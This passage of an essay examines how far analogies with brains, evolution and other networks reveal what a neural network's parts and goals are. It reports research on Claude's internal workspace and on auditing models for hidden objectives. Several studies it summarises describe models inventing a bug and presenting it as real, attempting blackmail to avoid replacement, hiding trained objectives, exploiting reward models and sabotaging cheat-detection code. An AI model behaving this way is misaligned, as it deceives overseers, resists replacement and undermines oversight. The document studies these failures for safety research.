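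log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × overall similarity + b₂ × match in responses + b₃ × match in connections

where p is the probability that the prediction is correct. If b₁ were close to zero once the other terms were included, overall resemblance would add nothing to what the specific matches already show. As a baseline, she would also need to know how often the same prediction came true for a randomly chosen unit in the same layer.

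It would be especially useful to compare the fruit network with a network of the same design trained on photographs without crates, and with a network of a different design trained on the original photographs. If the edge unit's role carried over more often to the second, the engineer should look for a source with similar training data before considering how many layers it has. Researchers could run this experiment today on small networks, but it would be much harder with large language models because few developers release copies trained from several seeds.

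## Whether matches with brains and human minds reveal functions in networks

Two networks may share features because programmers gave them the same design or trained them on the same photographs. A brain and an image network share neither, so a match between them is more surprising. Even so, the edge unit's likeness to a cell in the visual cortex probably has an ordinary explanation and may not be a clue to what the unit is for.

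### Why so many systems detect edges

Many kinds of training produce edge detectors. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct small patches of nature photographs while keeping as few units active as possible. The training used no labels and no recognition task, yet most of the units came to respond to edges, each at a particular position and orientation, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

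*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons changes according to how their activity is correlated. This process needs no error signal passed back through many layers. Some models that use only local rules of this kind develop orientation columns, which are groups of neighbouring cells that respond most strongly to edges of the same orientation. One can often describe such a rule as reducing an error, such as the error in reconstructing the input, but the cells don't need any signal about whether the animal recognised an object.

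The match with the cortex is therefore evidence of what the edge unit responds to, but it barely helps to show whether the unit serves labelling, reconstruction or something else. Hu and colleagues add that in image networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on that unit, although researchers have also found easily interpreted units that affect behaviour.

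In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image networks rely on shape. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard networks mostly answered "elephant", even though such networks have plenty of edge detectors. The researchers then trained a network of the same design on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless for identifying objects. This network relied mainly on shape. It would therefore be much safer to guess that an edge unit helps to recognise shapes in this network, or in one trained on plain silhouettes, than in a standard network.

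### From networks to mice

Sometimes researchers find a feature in a network before they see something like it in a brain. Olah and colleagues described units that respond to fine detail beside a smooth area. These are called high-low frequency detectors, because fine detail changes rapidly across the image. In 2021 Ludwig Schubert and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds them from simpler units and passes their output to later units that detect boundaries. No well-known type of brain cell matched them at the time.

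Two years later, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice. They recorded from many neurons, trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, and used it to design varied pictures that should all excite the same neuron. They checked the predictions by showing the pictures to mice. Some neurons preferred pictures with two parts, a fixed pattern on one side and a texture on the other that could shift without weakening the response. In natural photographs that excited these neurons, the division between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries where the fineness of detail changed.

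This result supports the analogy, though it was not quite a planned test of it. Ding and colleagues were looking for whatever excited the neurons, so they did not choose the cells for their likeness to the network's units. They also confirmed the responses in living animals, so the responses are not just a quirk that their predictive network shares with other networks. But this evidence shows only what the cells respond to. To show that mice use these cells to find boundaries, researchers would have to alter the cells' activity and see whether the animals get worse at telling objects from backgrounds.

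### Grid cells and the choice of target

Research on grid cells seemed to support a stronger claim about function. These cells, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at one of the points of a triangular lattice across the floor. Many neuroscientists think they help an animal work out its position from its own movements, which is called path integration. In 2018 two groups, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, and Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, trained networks to track position from speed and direction. Both found units with grid-like responses. Learning path integration seemed to be enough to produce the pattern, which would help explain why brains have it.

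In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended heavily on what the designers trained the networks to output. In many of these studies, the target was the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds near one location. Grid-like units appeared when each simulated cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of reduced activity, both of suitable width. With a simple peak instead, the networks could still track position but generally did not develop grid-like units. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the earlier successes came largely from choices the designers made after they knew which result they wanted.

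Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a mathematical theory of these networks, replied that the theory predicts when the lattice should appear, so many of the failures were to be expected. They also argued that an explanation of grid cells can legitimately include conditions beyond the task. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means that path integration alone does not reliably produce grid-like units. Because networks without the pattern did the same task, someone who finds such a unit in a new network can't safely infer that the network needs it to track position without testing the unit's role separately.

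### Brain-alignment scores

A brain-alignment score measures overall resemblance between a network and a brain. Researchers show people or animals a set of pictures or sentences, record their brain activity, and run the same material through a network. They then look for weights that predict the activity y at each recorded site from the activity x of the network's units:

predicted y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

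Researchers choose the weights using some of the material and test the predictions on the rest. Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers usually divide the result by a ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do. A score of 1 would mean the network predicts everything in the recording that is predictable.

Artificial networks can predict brain activity well. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting activity in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences, at least in some of their data.

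Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, describes both sides of the dispute about such results. Neuroscientists had long judged hand-designed models by how much variation the models explained, so anyone who rejects that standard for trained networks needs to say what has changed. Critics answer that a hand-designed model expresses a hypothesis, for example that the auditory system processes pitch and timing together. When a trained network predicts the same recordings better, nobody knows in advance which of its features are responsible, so scientists may have replaced one black box with another. Thompson illustrates how a model could predict everything but explain very little with an old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one.

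In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a network can predict brain activity well using the wrong features. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, since things with the outline of a cat usually have fur. A network that uses only texture could therefore predict activity in a brain area that represents only shape. To tell which feature a network uses, researchers need pictures that pair the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Bowers and colleagues noted that networks with high prediction scores often fail to match people in psychological experiments of this kind. Defenders of the networks replied that researchers can add those experiments to the benchmarks and treat today's networks as hypotheses to improve. That is a fair reply, but high scores on ordinary photographs are still weak evidence of shared mechanisms.

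Some high scores have mundane causes. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three datasets used to compare language models with brains. Earlier researchers had split the recordings at random into fitting and test sets, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Because brain activity changes slowly, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted it better than the language models did. When the team held out whole stretches for testing instead, sentence length and position accounted for the scores of untrained language models in the dataset they examined most closely. Trained models did somewhat better, but simple features and the meanings of individual words explained most of their success.

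Even without these problems, a score would be little evidence of what the edge unit does. The weighted sum includes every unit in a layer, and a unit can get a large weight because it happens to vary with something the brain area responds to. The fitting procedure does not test whether the network itself uses the unit.

### Language units

Researchers can also copy a neuroscientist's procedure instead of comparing activity as a whole. To find the language areas in a person's brain, neuroscientists often scan the person reading ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words, then pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. In work released in 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast on 18 language models, then switched off the units most selective for sentences. Switching off as few as 1% of a model's units this way caused large drops on language tests, while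 switching off the same number of random units did far less damage.

The intervention supports the claim that performance on these tests depends more on the chosen units than on random ones. Another useful comparison would be with units chosen for strong activity of any kind, since a random unit may have little effect on any task.

Calling the chosen units a "language network" suggests that they are organised like the human one, which is distinctive partly because so much thinking can go on without it. Some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can still do arithmetic, play chess or reason about what others believe. If the model's units are organised similarly, removing them should also leave a good deal of reasoning intact, as long as the test doesn't itself demand fluent reading and writing. Such a test is hard to design for a system that receives every problem as text.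 AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain areas for reasoning and for social thought. They found specialised units in some models, but the models differed considerably.

### A global workspace in a language model

A more ambitious comparison starts from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation. At any moment, a little information enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, so that a person can talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Its defenders offer the theory as an account of consciousness, but researchers can test its claims about how information moves without settling whether it explains consciousness.

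Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model built by Anthropic, where the study was done. They began with a single property of the human workspace, that people can put its contents into words. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers, h, for each token of text. The researchers calculated how a slight change in h would alter the list at the final layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

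J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

They then combined J with the weights that turn the final list into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. This gave them one direction in h for each token. More activity along the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point, on average across many contexts. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the part of the activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

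The lens found words that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in its middle layers. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers measured the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

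These directions might be no more important than others that represent the same idea. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate idea by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically explained only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space further on. This is unusually good evidence that the J-space has a causal role. A measure of overall resemblance would have given most weight to the outside part, even though swapping it had less effect on the answer.

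A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. The same kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps of numbers worked least often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens picks out the wrong directions for them.

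According to the human theory, well-practised tasks can bypass the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a range of layers. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but at the heaviest setting, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

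The Spanish result has another possible explanation. The researchers made the swap only across the tokens of the question, so the passage still contained much evidence that the text was Spanish. The model may have used several sources of information at once to continue the passage, as the body uses two kidneys to clean its blood. A test with line lengths is more convincing. The model could break lines at about the right width even when no character count appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the count, the number appeared in the J-space, and swapping it changed the model's answer.

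### Which parts of the human theory match

The theory also concerns how a workspace is built. Gurnee and colleagues tested some of these structural features and acknowledge that others are missing.

| Feature of the human theory | Test in the language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Reading the J-space while the model went through lists of words | About six unrelated words present at a time, with one or two in any single layer, but nearly all of an 80-word list from one category |
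| Broadcast to many processors | Measuring how strongly later parts amplify J-space directions | Up to about ten times as strongly as random directions |
| | Switching off the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content | Reports of a planted concept fell from 54% to 9%; switching off random heads caused no such fall |
| Ignition, an abrupt all-or-none entry | Blending two country names in the input in different proportions | Early layers followed the proportions; later layers settled on one country |
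| Separate specialised processors | No direct test | No evidence of clearly separate processors |
| Feedback loops that sustain the content | None, because information moves in one direction through the layers | Absent within a single pass |

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory's account of how neurons form a workspace, discussed drafts with the researchers and proposed further tests. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the brain's workspace should depend on particular cells with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. They regard this difference as a detail of implementation. That seems right for a claim about what a workspace does, but the difference matters when using the brain to predict which parts of a network to examine.

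The evidence for ignition is weaker than it may look in the table. When the researchers blended two country names, the model's activity as a whole also switched sharply from one to the other, and the J-space switched only somewhat sooner. A model that has to choose a next word may well need to settle on one country whether or not it has a workspace. In the brain, ignition also strengthens activity in the areas that first processed the stimulus. This can't happen in a single pass through a language model, because later layers don't feed back into earlier ones. The model can output a word and take it as input on the next pass, but this feeds back much less information.

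Similar capacity limits can also have different consequences. People can keep only about three or four items in working memory, and an item that drops out may be gone within seconds. When a word drops out of the J-space, the model's attention heads can still look it up in the earlier text. The model could hold two concepts at once but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache think these findings indicate limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

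In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a more basic problem with the evidence for broadcast. The Jacobian lens selects directions by their influence on what the model may write later, so it would be unsurprising if these directions had unusually wide effects. The selection method partly determines what the researchers find, but it did not guarantee that a swap would change an answer about currency and leave the next Spanish sentence unchanged.

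Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that using the word "workspace" can conflate. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning while others are not, and they think the study strongly supports it. A stronger claim is that the available representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects its contents have. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim, for which the study has the least evidence, is that the stream also connects specialised processors as the theory describes in humans.

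Neel Nanda, who leads a group at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, accepts the main experimental finding without relying on the comparison with people. He describes what was found as a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results. He argues that we should expect something like it in any network that solves problems in several steps. If many circuits produce the idea "basketball" and many others use it, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction to represent it, much as programmers agree on a standard data format. This explanation passes Yudkowsky's test because it makes sense to someone who has never heard of the human theory.

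In the external commentary, Nanda reports that he and two colleagues also tried the lens on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps changed the model's reports only weakly, and the middle layers formed a less distinct group than in Claude. Tests with several languages and with misspelt words worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model is weaker. In questions that needed an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so it's unclear whether this model took that step at all. We don't yet know how much of the finding carries over to other language models.

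### Panic, suppression and awareness

Psychological words are often the easiest way to describe a result, so they can add meaning without anyone noticing. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they told the model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the J-space more often than when they gave no instruction, though less often than when they told the model to concentrate on it. A leading explanation of the human effect is that people who suppress a thought also keep checking whether it has returned, and the checking brings it back. The model's effect may instead come only from reading the words for the concept, since in another test merely mentioning the concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

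Emotion words raise a similar difficulty. In one test, a version of Claude failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one and present it as real. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the decision changed. This means the activity there made words like "panic" more likely, but by itself it does not show that anything like panic caused the decision. To find out, researchers could remove the "panic" direction and see whether the model still invents the bug.

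In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reported that changing these representations altered the model's preferences and how often it cheated or attempted blackmail in tests. This supports a causal role for the representations, but it doesn't establish that they do what emotions do in people. Human fear usually lasts for a while after its cause has gone, and it changes attention, memory and the body's readiness to act. The model's representations follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, which may be closer to how a novelist keeps track of a character's feelings. Dehaene and Naccache note that the intensity of these representations varies continuously, but a representation of someone else's fear could vary in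 the same way.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues concerns "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested. They placed Claude in an invented office where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 runs, and it stated that the situation was a test in 71% of them. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

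Removing the directions clearly affected the blackmail rate, but Nanda suggests in the external commentary that the intervention may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing certain words. A model that can't write "this is a test" in its reasoning also can't read that sentence later and act on it. He still expects some direct effect, because the unaltered model refused even in runs where it did not mention a test. To separate the two effects, researchers could block the words from the model's output without changing its internal activity. If blackmail became as common as it did under the original intervention, "awareness" would be a misleading name for what that intervention removed.

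### What would show a shared mechanism

Two systems that share a mechanism should fail in similar ways as well as succeed in similar ways. A clock that runs slow in a warm room, for example, probably contains a pendulum. A theory of the human mind is therefore most useful when it predicts a failure in the network that we would not otherwise expect. If a network stores intermediate results in a common format, damaging that store should make the network worse at problems with unstated steps. Workspace theory and Nanda's account both predict this, so the removal experiments can't distinguish between them.

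A better test is whether different contents compete for one limited workspace, whatever task they belong to, as the human theory says they do. Researchers could give the model demanding mental arithmetic together with an unrelated fact that it fails to report, then weaken the arithmetic inside the model without altering the fact. If the fact became available for report, planning and answering new questions at once, that would be hard to explain unless the tasks shared a limited resource. If it became available for only some of these, or if the arithmetic had never kept it out, "workspace" would just be a convenient name for a collection of useful directions.

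The researchers would also need to identify the contents without relying on how those contents influence future words, or the result could again come from the choice of directions. They would then need to find the parts that control entry to the J-space and show that disabling them keeps out new content of every kind without affecting routine tasks. Gurnee and colleagues have found attention heads that relay content already in the J-space, but they have not yet identified the parts that control entry.

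## Whether a whole system's purpose can be inferred from other systems

Someone who knew what every part of a network contributes might still not know what the whole system is for. The makers may have intended one thing, training may have rewarded another, and the finished system may pursue a third goal or none.

An example adapted from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) shows how these can differ. A firm wants a robot that leads people out of burning buildings. It trains a program in simulated mazes by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries moves, a formula scores the results, and training makes high-scoring moves more likely. The formula gives one point for reaching a door. In the training mazes, every door is an exit and happens to be red.

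We can ask the makers what they intended and read the formula to see what training rewarded. The formula would also give a point for reaching a cupboard door. We therefore avoid Sober's problem of a designer with unknown goals, but we still don't know what the program pursues. It would have earned the same points in every training maze by heading for exits, for doors or for anything red. To find out which it heads for, we could put it in a building with a blue exit, a blue cupboard door and a red fire extinguisher, and see where it goes.

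Even then, we would know only which goal fits its behaviour. A program that heads for the extinguisher might just turn towards red automatically. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as pursuing a goal only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no goal of its own, because its designer did all the searching. To show that the program has a goal in this strict sense, researchers would have to find the objective inside it, alter it and see whether its plans change to match.

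### The analogy with evolution

People who worry that an AI system will pursue something its makers never wanted often argue from human evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on more copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. But people mostly care about food, friends, comfort and their families, and many decide not to have children. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that wants other things, and training might do the same.

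Hubinger and colleagues describe the structure that the two cases are supposed to share with a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the behaviour they produce, and E for an average over situations. O_base is the training objective, and O_mesa is whatever objective the system itself uses to choose its actions. The first equation describes training, which picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on O_base. O_mesa does not appear in that equation, so any O_mesa that leads to the same behaviour in training scores equally well.

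| | Evolution and humans (source) | Training and an AI system (target) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive analogy** | Selection favours genes by their effects on reproduction | Training favours weights by their effects on the score |
| | Selection acts on what organisms do, whatever their motives | Training scores what the system does, whatever its internal objective |
| | People now live in conditions unlike those of their ancestors | Users may put the system in situations unlike those in training |
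| **Negative analogy** | Selection changes genomes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself | Gradient descent changes the weights, which hold what the system has learned |
| | A genome has too few letters to specify every connection in a brain | Gradient descent computes an adjustment for every weight |
| | Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness | A language model reads a great deal about what people want |
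| | Nobody checked the results and tried again | Developers can test the system and retrain it |
| **Neutral analogy** | People plan towards goals that they represent | Not known for most systems |
| **Inferred similarity (Q)** | People pursue things other than reproductive success | ⇒ The system may pursue something other than its training objective |

Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy evocative and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist, but they warn that it would not survive close scrutiny. They also discuss the genome's limited capacity. For people to care directly about spreading their genes, DNA would have had to supply the idea of genes, because early humans could not have learned it from experience. A liking for food requires much less information in DNA, because people can taste food.

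### Pope's objections

Yudkowsky used the evolution argument in a podcast interview, and Quintin Pope replied that evolution teaches us almost nothing about how hard it is to give an AI the goals we want. His main objection is that evolution, through the genome, shaped the brain's way of learning and its built-in rewards, but each person acquires their values from experience. In his comparison, the genome corresponds to the training code that engineers write, and the brain's connections correspond to the weights. Evolution could therefore influence people's values only indirectly, which Pope likens to landing a plane at a chosen airport when you control only the shape of its body at take-off. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights directly.

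He also denies that modern life shows what happens to a trained system in new conditions. People today grew up in the modern world and learned from it, so compared with ancestral humans they are more like a second network trained on different data than the same network in a new setting. We should expect two networks with different training to differ more than one network does between two settings, so the comparison makes AI systems look less predictable than they are. Finally, evolution could not select for valuing genetic fitness before anyone had the idea of it, whereas a language model will probably understand what people want while developers are still training it.

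The objection about modern life is correct but incomplete, because the mismatch is older. Ancestral humans already wanted food and sex, not copies of their genes. Those wants led to children more reliably before contraception, so new conditions only exposed the mismatch. On the last point, understanding a goal is clearly not enough to make someone adopt it, since biologists understand genetic fitness and few of them try to maximise theirs. Pope could answer that they learned the concept after their values had formed and that nothing in their brains rewards them for acting on it. A language model usually learns about human wishes from text before anyone rewards it for good behaviour, which is a more hopeful order, but it also learns about many other things that it could come to pursue.

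The objection about the genome is probably the strongest of these, and it defeats any simple argument from what happened to humans to what will happen to AI systems. But access to the weights doesn't give access to the goal, because a program that seeks exits and one that seeks red things get the same score in the mazes.

People come to like ice cream because eating it sets off built-in rewards, and Pope concludes from this that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is difficult when the reward comes from another trained network. In the maze example, the firm could follow his advice perfectly and still not know what it had trained, because the program never did anything wrong in training.

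### Possible, likely and which goal

One clear example is enough to show that what a system does can differ from what it was selected or trained to do, and for neural networks that example no longer has to come from evolution. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program usually ran past it to the end.

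Neither case shows how often mismatches happen. Humans are a single example, and other animals are hardly independent ones. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when training can't distinguish between many objectives, most systems that do well will have a wrong one, because only one of them is right. This argument has the same weakness as Mill's counting of resemblances, since the number of wrong objectives depends on how we divide them up. Gradient descent may also be more likely to arrive at some objectives than others.

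Predicting which goal would result is harder still. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may favour goals based on things that are easy to detect and usually accompany a high score. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, and disliking pain is much simpler. This plausibly explains why human wants took the form they did, but redness and doors are both easy to detect, so it doesn't settle which goal the maze program has.

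The answer also depends on which system the AI is compared to. Matthew Barnett asks why people compare training to evolution rather than to learning within a person's lifetime. Children whose parents praise them for honesty often grow up to value honesty for its own sake, which is a much more comforting precedent than evolution. Both comparisons have some merit, but neither gives the probability that an AI will come to value what it was trained to value.

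### Models with a known goal

Researchers can study the problem more directly by deliberately training a goal into a model and then testing whether other people can find it. They call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers use them because, when bad behaviour arises naturally, they often don't know the true answer and can't easily control for other causes.

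*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind test. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 systematic errors that reward models supposedly make. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and finally trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. This is good evidence that it had acquired something like a general aim of pleasing reward models, because a set of separately trained habits would not have extended to the new cases.

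Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three of them found the objective. Those three used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Outside auditors of commercial models often have the same limited access.

People can play such a game only once, so later researchers automated it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent with similar tools found the same objective in 13% of its runs, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fix on an early idea. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower. Anthropic has since published a replication that applies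 the same three stages of training to an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, others from conversations that demonstrated it. All had further training not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

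The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across the sets of tools, its success rate averaged 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Someone who had tested these tools only on the easiest group would have recommended them for models on which they make the investigator less successful.

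### Planted goals and goals that arise

A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The change in their internal activity often revealed the subject, even when the models processed unrelated text.

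In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of training a quirk into a model affects how easily it can be found. They trained small language models to have a harmless quirk, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, using seven methods adjusted so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. The quirk was generally among the hardest to find when the researchers worked it into the model's normal later training. It was also hard to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers. A tool that describes internal activity in words identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model.

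More realistic models are not always harder to interpret, though. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from that study and found that a simpler tool tended to reveal more in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Narrow training can leave obvious traces, but it can also damage a model so badly that there is less to detect. Success on planted models might therefore overstate or understate how well a method would work on a deployed one.

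These quirks are also simpler than goals. For a closer comparison, we need cases in which researchers trained for one thing and got another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses a language-model version of the red doors. In the training conversations, users give only correct answers and the model agrees with them, so the conversations fit both "say what is true" and "agree with the user". The researchers then test whether the model also agrees with wrong answers.

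In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained on medicine, finance or sports. On prompts outside their training subject, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. The researchers deliberately supplied the narrow training, but nobody deliberately trained the models to show the broader behaviour that resulted. Most of the answers were still acceptable, which one would not expect from a system that steadily pursued harm and did not try to hide it. The models may instead have learned to play an unpleasant character some of the time.

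In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary training. They taught a model about ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. If the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from the reward alone what the model would go on to do.

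*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this effect outside a company's own training. It proposes that a model organism should have roughly the same training history as the model it stands for, in the hope that their internal representations will roughly match. This condition is sensible, but the expected match needs testing, since Pythia and GPT-2 both learned to predict ordinary text but developed different circuits for the same task.

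### What direct evidence adds

Evidence from the system itself can narrow down its goal in ways that its training history cannot. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August 2026 that inferred the apparent motive of a group of AI agents from records of their activity and reasoning. Investigators can use such records to distinguish between motives that would have led to the same actions. The records can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning may omit something that influenced it, and a motive in one episode may not be a lasting goal.

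Interventions can help with both problems. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found directions in a model's activity that were linked to disreputable characters, and changing the activity along those directions made misaligned answers more or less common. This supports the idea that the model was playing a character, without relying on a comparison with evolution. Without such evidence, an auditor may be able to tell that a behaviour serves some purpose but not which one, like the people with the captured German machines.

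### From a studied model to a deployed one

Companies already draw conclusions about deployed models from models deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and on two harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two. Treutlein and colleagues take this to suggest that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

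The claim is suitably limited to overt sabotage, but five models are very few. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The result also doesn't extend to a model that hides its aim. Suppose, with an invented figure, that there is a 10% chance that a deployed model has a hidden goal, and that an audit never reports a goal that isn't there. If the audit finds a real goal with probability d, then after a clean result the chance of a hidden goal is

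0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

With the 51.3% success rate from the easiest *AuditBench* models, this comes to about 5%. With the 22.2% rate from the hardest, it is about 8%, so the audit has hardly changed the estimate. Before relying on a clean result, we need to know which group the deployed model resembles in the ways that affect detection.

The analogy is better supported if the studied model acquired its goal at a similar stage of training to the deployed one, from similar data and rewards. Wang and colleagues would also check that the studied model has kept its general abilities and that its reasoning and internal activity still look normal. The method should work on models built from several base models and with several training recipes, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and it should correctly identify harmless models as well as bad ones.

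The most convincing test would use goals that nobody planted. A developer could save versions of its models found to have picked up an unwanted goal in ordinary training. It could establish the goal by intervening on the models and by running tests in which rival goals lead to different actions, then give the models to auditors who know nothing about them. If methods developed on planted goals worked about as well on these models, that would be measured evidence for trusting the methods on the next one. The auditors should still write down how the deployed model would act in a few unfamiliar situations if it had the suspected goal, and then test it in those situations. This avoids the extrapolator's circle, because they can check a few predictions without first working out the deployed model's goal from scratch.
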